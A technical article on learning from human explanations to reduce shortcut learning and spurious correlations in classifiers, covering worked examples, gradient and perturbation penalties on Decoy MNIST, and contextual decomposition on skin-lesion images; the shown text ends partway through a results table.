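# Learning from explanations to reduce spurious correlations and systematic bias in models

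## Why more labels cannot remove some biases, and what an explanation adds

Supervised learning is the standard way to train a classifier. People collect examples and label each with the answer they want. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs match the labels. Finally, developers test the model on examples they set aside from the same collection. Neither training nor testing records why a label is right, so a model can match the labels using a feature unrelated to the task. It will also pass the test if the set-aside examples contain the same feature.

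A link of this kind between a feature and the label is a *spurious correlation*. It holds in the training data but is not part of the intended task, and it can fail to hold when the model is used. A spuriously correlated feature that a model relies on is a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the word for the resulting decision rule, which does well on standard benchmarks and fails under harder conditions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects some well-known cases. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, another recognised wolves by snow, and a pneumonia detector picked up markers specific to the hospital that took the X-ray. Gender or race can also be a shortcut. A model may then make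 systematic errors on a minority group while its average accuracy stays high, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes.

*Explanation supervision* trains a model on information about why an output is right, as well as on the output itself. This information is usually a *rationale*, a reason a person gives for a label by marking words or pixels or by writing a sentence. Whether a rationale removes a bias depends on where the bias came from, and in particular on whether more labels would have removed it anyway.

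### Ambiguous data, biased labels, incomplete rewards

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between what the training signal rewards and what its designers intended. Its most studied source is ambiguous data. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did, which left 4,038 training examples. Both "judge the sentiment" and "look for a mention of ambiance" fit these examples. Even a million more reviews filtered the same way would fit both rules equally well.

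In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They found that models trained identically except for the random seed could behave quite differently when test conditions changed. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the best possible score on the training distribution requires the spurious feature. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, so a model that ignores them can score worse.

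Biased labels cause a different problem. Suppose that annotators mark any comment that mentions a certain religion as abusive. A single rule fits these labels best, but it is wrong. Further labels from the same annotators only make the estimate of that rule more precise.

When training scores behaviour instead of matching labels, the reward can be incomplete. If a delivery robot earns points for speed and loses none for broken parcels, the highest-scoring behaviour may well break parcels, and more practice brings the robot closer to it. The scores often come from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. The reward can then also be ambiguous, because if two reward functions rank every compared pair the same way, collecting more such pairs cannot distinguish them.

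More of the same data will not fix ambiguous data, biased labels or an incomplete reward. When several rules fit ambiguous data equally well, an explanation only has to indicate which one the model should learn. If the labels are biased or the reward is incomplete, the explanation contradicts the training signal and has to outweigh it, which will reduce measured performance.

### An example with two features

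In a simple example, each input consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 or −1 and determines the label, y = x₁. The second, x₂, is +3 or −3 and does not affect the label, but in the training data it always has the same sign as x₁. For instance, x₁ could represent an animal's shape and x₂ the background, which is the stronger signal.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, called the logit, and converts it into a probability for the class +1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The *margin* of an example is its label (+1 or −1) times its logit. A positive margin means the classifier is right, and a larger positive margin means it is more confident.

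Gradient descent starts here with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), each example moves the weights along y·(x₁, x₂), by an amount that shrinks as its margin grows. In this dataset y·(x₁, x₂) equals (1, 3) for every example in both classes, so every step goes along (1, 3) and the weights stay in the ratio 1:3.

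Suppose training has reached the weights (0.4, 1.2). A training example then has a margin of 0.4 × 1 + 1.2 × 3 = 4, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98. Flipping the background, so that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3, changes the logit to 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2 and lowers that probability to 0.04. The model has learned something about the causal feature, since its weight has the correct sign, but that feature supplies only a tenth of the training margin and the shortcut supplies the rest.

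More data of the same kind changes nothing, because every example pushes the weights identically and the average push is the same over ten examples as over ten million. Longer training does not help either. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when some linear rule classifies the data without error, gradient descent moves the direction of the weights toward that of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Here that solution is (0.1, 0.3), so the ratio between the weights stays the same.

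Held-out data from the same source cannot expose the problem, because every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 4 produces the same outputs on that data. One such pair is (4, 0), which ignores the background. The labels fit both pairs equally well, so the selection of (0.4, 1.2) over (4, 0) is due to a property of the algorithm.

### When a few examples break the link

If the background is reversed in 5% of the examples, the labels exclude every rule in which the background outweighs the causal feature, and the max-margin solution becomes (1, 0). Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study nearly the same dataset as an abstract version of telling cows on grass from camels on sand. They observe that with any share of exceptions, the max-margin rule gives the background no weight.

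Getting there takes a while. The first step now goes along (1, 2.7), since 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7, so the model at first learns the shortcut almost in full. Later the opposing pushes on w₂ balance when 3w₂ is about half of ln(0.95/0.05), which puts w₂ near 0.49, while w₁ keeps growing with the logarithm of the training time t. When w₁ reaches 4, the model gives the flipped example's correct class a probability of about 0.92. Nagarajan and colleagues prove for a wider class of tasks that the shortcut's relative contribution shrinks only as 1/ln t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger, so a model whose training stops early still relies partly on the shortcut.

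The amount of data matters here, unlike in the fully correlated case. A sample of 20 examples has a 36% chance of containing no exceptions, which would leave the learner with fully correlated data again. In a sample of 100, the chance is 0.6%. Collecting more labeled examples therefore supplies the evidence needed to correct the bias. The main benefit of the explanation "ignore the background" is that it would lead to the same correction with fewer examples.

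Such savings can be large. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, built an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether one integer occurs more often than another in a sequence, and an index number in the sequence determined which integers to compare. With 5,000 training examples and explanations retrieved from past examples, accuracy passed 98%. Without explanations, accuracy rose slowly with more labels, from below 65% on 5,000 examples to 87% on 50,000.

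Any claim that explanations reduce bias can therefore be tested by checking whether a model trained only on labels stays wrong as the data grow. If its accuracy on the exceptions keeps rising, the explanation is a substitute for more labels, perhaps a cheap one. If its accuracy stays flat, the explanation provides information that the labels lack. When a study doesn't vary the amount of data, the next best evidence is the share of exceptions in the training set.

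It is only a clue, though, because a model can still fail when 10% of its training examples are exceptions to the shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples. Each had a causal feature that perfectly predicted the label, a shortcut feature ten times as large, and 298 noise features. The shortcut did not match the label in about a tenth of the examples. The model classified every training example correctly, but it got fewer than 40% right on test data with the correlation reversed, which is worse than guessing. It had used the shortcut to classify most training examples and the noise features to memorise the exceptions.

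This still seems to be a shortage of data, though a severe one. A model can memorise the exceptions only while it has many noise features relative to the number of exceptions. If the input size stayed fixed and the examples were unlimited, no weights on the noise features could fit all the exceptions, and the max-margin rule would drop the shortcut. Puli and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no explanations, a loss that pushes all margins towards a common value. That remedy would not help in the fully correlated case, because the background-only rule already gives every example the same margin.

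A spurious correlation that holds for nearly all examples can have the same effect as one that holds for all of them. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small neural network that had to learn whether two inputs differ, while a third input usually matched the label. They let the share of exceptions shrink towards zero as the input grows. Accuracy then tends to 100% on the examples that fit the correlation and to 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. When the share of exceptions stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but does not unlearn the shortcut.

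Experiments with corrective methods are consistent with this, at least on artificial data. On a set of altered handwritten digits, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found that these methods gave no substantial gain over ordinary training when the correlation was 85% or lower. At 95%, most methods gained roughly 5–10% in AUROC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate two classes. Results on real chest X-rays varied more.

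This argument applies only to more data of the same kind. Different data can remove the ambiguity without any explanation. In the animal example, a few hundred photographs of camels on grass would be enough. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that large robot datasets strengthen spurious correlations when they combine narrow collections with nothing in common, while shared objects or viewpoints across collections weaken them. Explanations are most useful when such examples can't be obtained or are more expensive to collect than explanations.

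### How an explanation enters training

Hase and Bansal take an explanation to be whatever people offer when someone asks why a data point has its label. Many methods build this into training through one objective, which Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give for image classifiers and Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, for text:

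total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss compares the model's outputs with the labels. The explanation loss compares an explanation of the model's output with the human rationale. The model's explanation is often an *attribution*, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One simple attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to each input. The weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the prediction loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

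In the two-feature example, "x₂ is irrelevant" can be written as an explanation loss of w₂². The prediction loss depends only on w₁ + 3w₂, so training can shrink w₂ and adjust w₁ to keep the fit the same. Any λ above zero therefore drives w₂ towards zero in the long run. When the labels are biased, relying less on the irrelevant feature worsens the fit to them, so λ has to be large enough to outweigh that loss.

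Some methods fit the formula only loosely. Hase and Bansal distinguish explanations that serve as extra targets for the model to predict, as extra inputs, or as priors, meaning constraints on which weights training is likely to reach. Other methods turn a rationale into new training examples, for instance images cut down to the object that matters. What a person has to supply also differs:

| Form | What a person supplies | Evidence it names |
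|---|---|---|
| Marked input | The words or pixels that matter, or a region that does not | Usually right; wrong if the marks cover a known artefact |
| Concept | Examples with and without some feature, such as a watermark, which together define a direction in the model's internal representation | Usually wrong |
| Counterfactual | A judgement on whether a slightly altered input should keep its label | Wrong if the label stays, right if it changes |
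| Sentence | A reason in ordinary language, for one example or a whole task | Either |
| Reason for a rule | The purpose behind a principle that governs many outputs | Usually right |

If a person names x₁ as the right evidence and the method only requires the model to use it, the biased weights (0.4, 1.2) already satisfy that requirement. Naming the right evidence rules out these weights only if the method also treats everything else as wrong, which is safe only if the person has marked all the right evidence. Naming the wrong evidence targets the shortcut directly, but someone must notice the shortcut first.

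Hase and Bansal ran into a version of this difficulty in an experiment where a second pair of integers agreed with the causal pair throughout training. They added the causal pair to the input as the explanation. In the test data the two pairs agreed only half the time, and accuracy was about 75%, which is what a rule that mixes both pairs would reach. The input contained the right reason, but nothing in the training connected it with how the model computed its answer. The same explanation also failed when the two pairs were unrelated in training, so the correlation was not the only obstacle. Evidently the network never learned to use the two added numbers as an instruction.

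### Measures of bias and measures of explanations

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to bias. Researchers usually instead group the test examples by both label and shortcut, for example into cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and measure accuracy in each group. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these accuracies. *Average group accuracy* is their mean, with each group counting equally regardless of size. Delzer and Bender use datasets in which two groups hold 49% of the examples each and the other two hold 1% each. On such data, a classifier that uses only the shortcut would have an overall accuracy of 98%, an average group accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

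D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. One measures accuracy separately for each group. Another tests the model under a *distribution shift*, a difference between training and test data, which here usually breaks the spurious correlation. The third alters a single input, for example by swapping the background or the name of a religion, and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For classifiers that affect social groups, the quantity of interest is often the gap in error rates between those groups. All of these measures require someone to have identified the shortcut.

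People easily confuse two measures of a model's explanations. *Plausibility* is how well an explanation agrees with the human rationale, for example the share of an attribution that falls inside the marked object. *Faithfulness* (Dembinsky and colleagues also call it fidelity) is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. A common check is to alter the highest-scoring parts of the input and see whether the output changes more than when low-scoring parts are altered.

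The weights (0.4, 1.2) show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. An explanation that credits x₁ with the whole decision is plausible but unfaithful, while one that credits x₂ with nine tenths of it is faithful, but people would rightly find it implausible. A faithful explanation of a biased model should therefore look implausible. When training has directly rewarded plausibility, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the bias has gone, because training may have changed the explanation more than the model's behaviour.

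### What the method takes for granted

Explanation supervision requires someone who knows the right reason for a label, not just the label itself. Hartmann and Sonntag, drawing on earlier work, warn that human explanations can be incomplete or subjective, and that a person who labels an example correctly may still give an invalid reason for it, because explaining takes deeper knowledge than labelling. A radiologist, for example, may recognise a disease without being able to outline every pixel that indicates it. Explanations also take longer to collect: in one early study cited in their survey, annotators who marked the relevant passages of a document took twice as long as those who only labelled it, so a method that halves the number of examples needed may save no labour.

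The other assumption is that the reason is not biased. This is often reasonable when the data are ambiguous, since people know that snow in the background does not make an animal a wolf. It is much less safe when the bias comes from the labels, because the same people usually supply both the labels and the reasons. An annotator who labels a comment abusive because it mentions a religion may well mark the religion's name as the reason. The explanation loss and the prediction loss then both push the model to rely on that name, and a larger λ can strengthen the bias.

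## Handwritten digits with a grey square: penalising the wrong evidence

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that even simple networks classify well. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) turned it into a test for shortcuts, called Decoy MNIST, by placing a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness identifies the digit. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), it is 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 3 has a light square of brightness 180 and every 7 a dark one of brightness 80. In the test images, the brightness is random.

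Their network had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. After training on ordinary MNIST, it got 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images right. After training on Decoy MNIST, it got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. A network that used only the square would get about 10% of the test images right, so this one had also learned a fair amount about digits. Ross and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the square is not very simple to read and the digits are not very complex. The shade matches the label in every training image, so more images of the same kind would not help.

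They then marked the square in each training image as irrelevant and penalised the network for relying on the marked pixels. Test accuracy returned to what the same network reaches without squares. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* and got 78.9% accuracy with labels alone and 98.8% with the penalty, again matching the accuracy without squares. As a control, they marked arbitrary pixels instead, which raised accuracy by 3.3 points rather than 19.9, so most of the gain depends on marking the right pixels.

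### The loss, term by term

The penalty acts on the *input gradient*, the output's derivative with respect to each pixel, which is large where a small change to the pixel would change the output noticeably. For a single image, the loss is

loss = −log p(correct class) + λ₁ · Σⱼ Aⱼ (∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary prediction loss. The last is weight decay, which keeps the model's weights θ small. In the middle term, Aⱼ is 1 if the annotator marked pixel j as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. This term adds up the squared gradients only inside the mask. An image without a mask adds nothing to it, so annotators can mark any number of images.

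The two-feature example suggests why the penalty sums the log-probabilities of all the classes, including the wrong ones. With two classes, the sum is log p + log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the logit is 1 − 2p. At the weights (0.4, 1.2), a training example has margin 4 and p = 0.982, so the derivative is −0.964. The logit changes by 1.2 for each unit of x₂, so the gradient on x₂ is −0.964 × 1.2 = −1.157, and the penalty is its square, about 1.34. If the penalty used only the correct class, the derivative would be 1 − p = 0.018 and the penalty about 0.0005. A confident model would then receive almost no penalty, however much it relied on the background. In their experiments, Ross and colleagues found the difference small, with the sum giving slightly more stable results.

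The weights (4, 0) fit the labels equally well, with a cross-entropy of 0.018 per example, but their penalty is zero because the logit does not depend on x₂. Flipping the background therefore leaves the probability of the correct class at 0.98 instead of lowering it to 0.04.

Held-out accuracy, the usual guide for choosing λ₁, would favour a model that reads the squares, because the held-out images contain them too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal, which in most of their experiments meant λ₁ = 1000. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value reduced the network to guessing. This makes sense, since a model with a constant output has no gradients to penalise.

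A small number of masks can be enough. In a second artificial dataset, of 5 × 5 colour images, two rules fitted every label: the four corners match, or the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule from every random start. Penalising the corners made it learn the other rule once about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, had masks. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some of them. With too few masks or too small a λ₁, the network often learned a mixture of both rules. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues needed only a few dozen masks.

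### When nobody has marked the shortcut

Ross and colleagues also propose find-another-explanation, a procedure for data without masks. It trains one model normally and computes its input gradients on every training example. In each example it marks the inputs whose gradient is at least some fraction of the largest one, often 0.67, and trains a second model with a penalty on its gradients at those inputs. It then marks the second model's inputs in the same way, trains a third model with a penalty on both sets, and so on. The procedure stops when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

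In the two-feature example, the first model has weights (0.4, 1.2). The gradient on x₁ is a third of the gradient on x₂, so only x₂ is marked. The second model can't use x₂, so it relies on x₁. By the third round, both features are marked and no accurate rule remains. Similarly, the models trained on the 5 × 5 images learned first the corner rule and then the top-row rule, after which explanations were noisy and accuracy was low.

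On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained without squares, though no annotations marked the squares. By the last round, some models had begun to use the squares again. This suggests that the procedure produces models that use different evidence, in an order that depends on what is easiest to learn. If the first model had learned the digits, the procedure would presumably have pushed the second towards the squares. A person therefore still has to provide the explanation, but does so by choosing the model with acceptable reasons from a few trained models instead of marking many images beforehand.

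### Flat at the training points, steep in between

A gradient describes the model only near the input at which it is computed. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, calling input gradients first-order explanations. This limitation can matter a great deal for a neural network, though not for the linear model above, which has the same gradient everywhere.

Suppose a network computes the logit 4·s(x₂), where s is −1 for x₂ below −1, +1 for x₂ above +1, and linear in between. Two ordinary hidden units can compute s. In the training data x₂ is always +3 or −3, where s is flat, so the gradient on x₂ and the penalty are both zero at every training point. The margin is 4 and the cross-entropy is 0.018, the same as for the good weights (4, 0). Yet the network's output depends only on the background, and flipping the background lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.98 to 0.02.

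This is the main technical objection to the method. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) develop it in detail in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They analyse a regression task with two inputs, one of them a shortcut, using a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole functions. Its length scale sets how far an input must change before the output can change much. They require the slope along the shortcut to be exactly zero at every training point, then derive a lower bound on how much the output still changes when the shortcut changes. The bound grows with the size of the change in the shortcut and becomes small only when the length scale is large, meaning the function is very smooth.

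The usual way to make a neural network's function smoother is to increase weight decay. But weight decay applies to relevant and irrelevant inputs alike, so it also weakens the model's response to the right evidence. Heo and colleagues illustrate this on a toy dataset whose second coordinate should not matter. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary ran vertically past each training point, as it should, but curved between them. It straightened only under strong weight decay.

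Their alternative is to change the marked region and require the prediction to stay right:

loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε·m), y)

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, m is the mask, and ε ranges over all changes of at most κ to each marked pixel. In the two-feature example, κ = 6 is enough to turn x₂ = 3 into −3. The step-shaped network then has a worst-case margin of −4 and a loss of about 4.02, while the weights (4, 0) keep their loss of 0.018. The perturbation term therefore penalises the network that the gradient penalty missed, but only if κ is large enough. With κ = 1, x₂ stays between 2 and 4, where s is flat, so the perturbations don't change the network's loss.

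Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random noise in the marked region. The second uses gradient steps to search for the most damaging change, the same way researchers construct adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a model). The third, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. This gives a guaranteed lower limit for the correct class's logit and upper limits for the others. Training then improves this worst-case combination. Interval bound propagation takes little compute but works badly for networks with more than a few layers.

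Perturbation works less well when the marked region is large. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear case in which D irrelevant inputs each equal the label and one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs leaves them with a combined weight of D/(D + K). If K is 10, ten irrelevant inputs get half of the total weight, and ninety get 90%. Independent noise on many pixels averages out, so a model can still recover the shortcut by combining them. The calculation covers only random noise, but searching for the worst change also gets harder as the number of pixels grows.

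The two approaches fail for different reasons, and combining them worked best. Heo and colleagues tested this on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half of the image, swaps sides with the digit at random, and points to a wrong digit in every test image. Accuracy was 15.1% with labels alone, 67.6% with the search for damaging changes, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, and 96.9% with both together. Accuracy on the worst digit rose from 46.2% with the gradient penalty to 95.8% with the combination. To see why, they examined the gradients and found that the penalty had made those on the decoy tiny but had also shrunk those on the digit, so the decoy's were still about a quarter as large as the digit's. Interval training left much larger gradients overall, but the decoy's were only a twentieth as large as the digit's.

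Heo and colleagues report that all the methods did equally well on an earlier version of Decoy MNIST, so they made the dataset harder. They also chose each method's settings using validation images in which the decoy was wrong. A developer who can produce such images could also train on them, and would then hardly need masks.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) compares methods on the small-square version and proposes a single penalty to serve the purpose of both interval training and the gradient penalty. It penalises the largest masked gradient anywhere within some distance of the training point, rather than only the gradient at that point. If the slope stays below a limit along a path, the output changes by at most that limit times the distance moved. This penalty would rule out the step-shaped network, because any path from x₂ = 3 to −3 crosses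 the steep part. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% from labels alone, 85.4% with the original gradient penalty, 88.1% with interval training and the gradient penalty combined, and 94.7% with the version of the new penalty that uses guaranteed bounds. That version also continued to perform well when most images had no mask.

Average test accuracy on the different versions, in per cent:

| Study and decoy | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Interval training | Both |
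|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, small square | 55 | about 96 | not tested | not tested |
| Friedrich and colleagues, small square | 78.9 | 98.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Ghitu and colleagues, small square | 63.9 | 92.2 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Heo and colleagues, half the image | 15.1 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 96.9 |

With a small square, the simple penalty removes most of the damage, and the refinements add a few points on average and rather more for the worst group. The gap that Heo and colleagues describe becomes serious when the shortcut covers much of the image. Closing it takes more computing time. On a set of skin photographs, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, and training with the combined methods took 3.5 or 7 times as long.

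### Does ruling out wrong evidence teach the right evidence?

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, raise other objections to the penalty. They argue that a model that has learned to avoid one wrong reason has not necessarily learned the right one, and that people can point to the right reason more easily than they can list every mistake a model might make. If someone already knows the shortcut, they argue, removing it from the data is simpler than penalising its use. They add that the gradients of the two losses may point in opposite directions and cancel during training.

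Their own method therefore starts from a mask marking the decisive part of the image. They split an image classifier into a feature extractor and a final classifier, insert a linear *mapping layer* between them, and alternate between two training steps. In the first step, the label loss updates the whole network. In the second, the extractor also processes a copy of the image with everything outside the mask blanked out, and the mapping layer learns to map the full image's features close to those of the copy. Only the mapping layer changes in this step, so the second loss does not alter the extractor's weights.

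They tested it on simple drawings and on photographs of two bird species that differ visibly only in beak size, with a mask over the beak. They then added coloured squares that revealed the class in training. On 60 bird photographs with squares, test accuracy was 69.8% from labels alone, 73.3% with the gradient penalty and 87.8% with their method. Without any squares, the figures were 68.4%, 74.9% and 86.0%. The squares hardly hurt any of the methods, so the bird result mostly shows that masks help when there are few photographs.

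The drawings of foxes and cats are more informative, because Tao and Shokri varied the number of examples. The two animals differ in head shape, triangular or round, and the mask covers a corner or an arc of the head. Without planted squares, accuracy from labels alone rose from 59% with 50 drawings to 84% with 1,000, so the explanation there substituted for more labels. With planted squares, it stayed between 57% and 62% over the same range, as one would expect when the labels can't determine which feature the model should use. The gradient penalty did no better, at 56% to 61%. Tao and Shokri's method reached 70% to 73%, so it supplied information that the labels lacked. But it didn't eliminate the shortcut, since the same method reached 90% with 1,000 drawings and no squares. Tao and Shokri say that they can't make a model use only the right reasons.

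The gradient penalty's poor results in these tests are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Ross and colleagues designed the penalty for masks that mark the wrong evidence, but the masks in these tests marked the decisive region and not the squares. If the penalty treated everything outside the mask as wrong, it also discouraged the network from using the rest of the head, which is good evidence.

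Rewarding the right evidence does not reliably remove a shortcut either. Friedrich and colleagues tested HINT, which rewards a model for attributing its output to the right region. On Decoy MNIST it scored 96.6%, nearly as well as the penalty. On a version with pictures of clothing instead of digits, it scored 58.2%, no better than training on labels alone, while the penalty scored 89.4%. They assume that the reward was not enough to overcome the shortcut. That fits the two-feature example, where the biased weights would already have earned such a reward. This explanation may be incomplete, however, because HINT gained 21 points on the same clothing data when the masks were incomplete. This odd result suggests unstable training, and one dataset is limited evidence.

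The same comparison tested removing a known shortcut from the data, using a method that added copies of the training images with the marked square altered. With correct masks, this method matched the penalty on Decoy MNIST, gaining 20 points. With masks that covered only part of the square, it gained 6.7 points, while the penalty still gained 19.6. The rest of the square remained visible in the altered copies and still indicated the digit. Ross and colleagues had anticipated that human marks may be imprecise, so they chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked pixels.

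The objection is strongest when there are several shortcuts. Decoy MNIST contains just two kinds of evidence, so ruling out the square leaves only the digit. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model in which some shortcuts are neutralised and others are missed. When all the features match the label perfectly in training, each contributes to the max-margin decision in proportion to the square of its size, which explains the ratio of 1 to 9 in the two-feature example. The model classifies a test example correctly if the real feature and the remaining shortcuts that agree with the label together outweigh the remaining shortcuts that disagree. Alavi neutralises a shortcut by randomising it, but the same rule would hold if a penalty were strong enough to drive the shortcut's weight to zero.

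Suppose the animal's shape contributes 4, the background 5 and a watermark 3. If the background flips and the watermark still agrees, the total is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, and the model is right. If an annotator notices only the watermark and masks it, the same example gets 4 − 5 = −1, and the model is wrong, because the watermark had been accidentally offsetting the background. Alavi proves that neutralising more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of flips, though it can lower accuracy on particular groups. Deep networks trained on images showed the same pattern. Masking only the background would have been enough, because the shape's 4 outweighs the watermark's 3 even when they disagree. An incomplete set of masks can therefore work, as long as it covers the strongest shortcuts. Friedrich and colleagues conclude from their own comparison that people should mark both the right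 evidence and the wrong.

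## Skin lesions and chest X-rays: marking the relevant part of a medical image

Medical image collections contain shortcuts that nobody added deliberately, unlike the grey squares in Decoy MNIST. One public collection of skin photographs, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), has 19,372 images of benign lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch, such as a plaster, beside the lesion, but none of the malignant images do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) found in *Interpretations are Useful* that an ordinary network learns to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless.

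More images of the same kind would not correct this, because every image with a patch in the data is benign. Half of the benign images have no patch, so the network still has to learn something about lesions to separate those images from the malignant ones. But it could classify a melanoma as benign if there is a patch next to it.

Rieger and colleagues used a program to mark the patches instead of marking them by hand. It divided each image into segments of similar colour and picked out those whose average colour was far from that of typical Caucasian skin. This saves labour, but on darker skin the same rule could presumably mislabel the skin itself as a patch.

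### Splitting the output in two

Their penalty replaces the input gradient with *contextual decomposition*, which splits a network's logit into two terms:

logit = β + γ

Here β is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels, such as the patch, and γ is everything else. At the input, β holds the patch's pixels and γ holds the rest. Each linear layer multiplies both parts by its weights and divides its bias between the two results in proportion to their sizes. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The method applies the ReLU to β alone to get the new β, then subtracts this from the unit's actual output to get the new γ. The two parts therefore add up to the network's actual activations at every layer.

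In the two-feature example, the weights (0.4, 1.2) give the training input (1, 3) a logit of 4, of which β = 3.6 comes from the background x₂. The step-shaped network that the gradient penalty failed to penalize has the logit 4·[ReLU(x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 1)] − 4, which at x₂ = 3 is 4·(4 − 2) − 4 = 4. The gradient there is zero, but no other input contributes to the logit, so contextual decomposition assigns all of it to the background, and a penalty on β would penalize this network.

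Training minimises

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ |β − target|

where the sum runs over the marked groups and the target for a patch is zero. The split needs only a forward pass, so training avoids the second derivatives that the gradient penalty requires. It also works when the early layers are frozen, and Rieger and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network that had already learned from ordinary photographs. When every layer trains, the advantage in speed disappears. On Decoy MNIST, one pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with their penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with neither.

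### Did the patches stop mattering?

The table gives the results on skin images. AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one, so random guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions that the model finds with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
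|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Labels only, patched images removed | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The gain is real but small, and deleting the patched images from the training set achieves about half of it. The gradient penalty did poorly, but this is weak evidence against it because Rieger and colleagues didn't have enough memory to use large batches or search widely for good settings.

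A bigger problem is that the test set contains no malignant lesions with a patch. This is the group in which the shortcut would cause harm, so nobody can compute worst-group accuracy, and a model can even score higher on the full test set by using the patch. Heatmaps from a different attribution method did show less weight on the patches after training, which is encouraging but doesn't measure errors.

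The penalty also did not affect shortcuts that nobody had marked. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, and the networks learned to use it with or without the penalty. Unmarked shortcuts can carry a lot of information. *CAMEO* (2026) cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which skin classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion had been removed from the image, apparently by using rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame.

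In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues ran a kind of test that was not possible with the patches. They added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the melanoma images in a later ISIC collection, then inserted the circle into test images of every class. The table shows accuracy on those test images, in per cent, for three types of network. All the models scored between 77% and 87% on images without the inserted circle.

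| Network | Labels only | Gradient penalty, true masks | Concept penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 25 | 73 | 64 |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 28 | 51 | 76 |
| ViT (transformer) | 27 | 59 | 31 |

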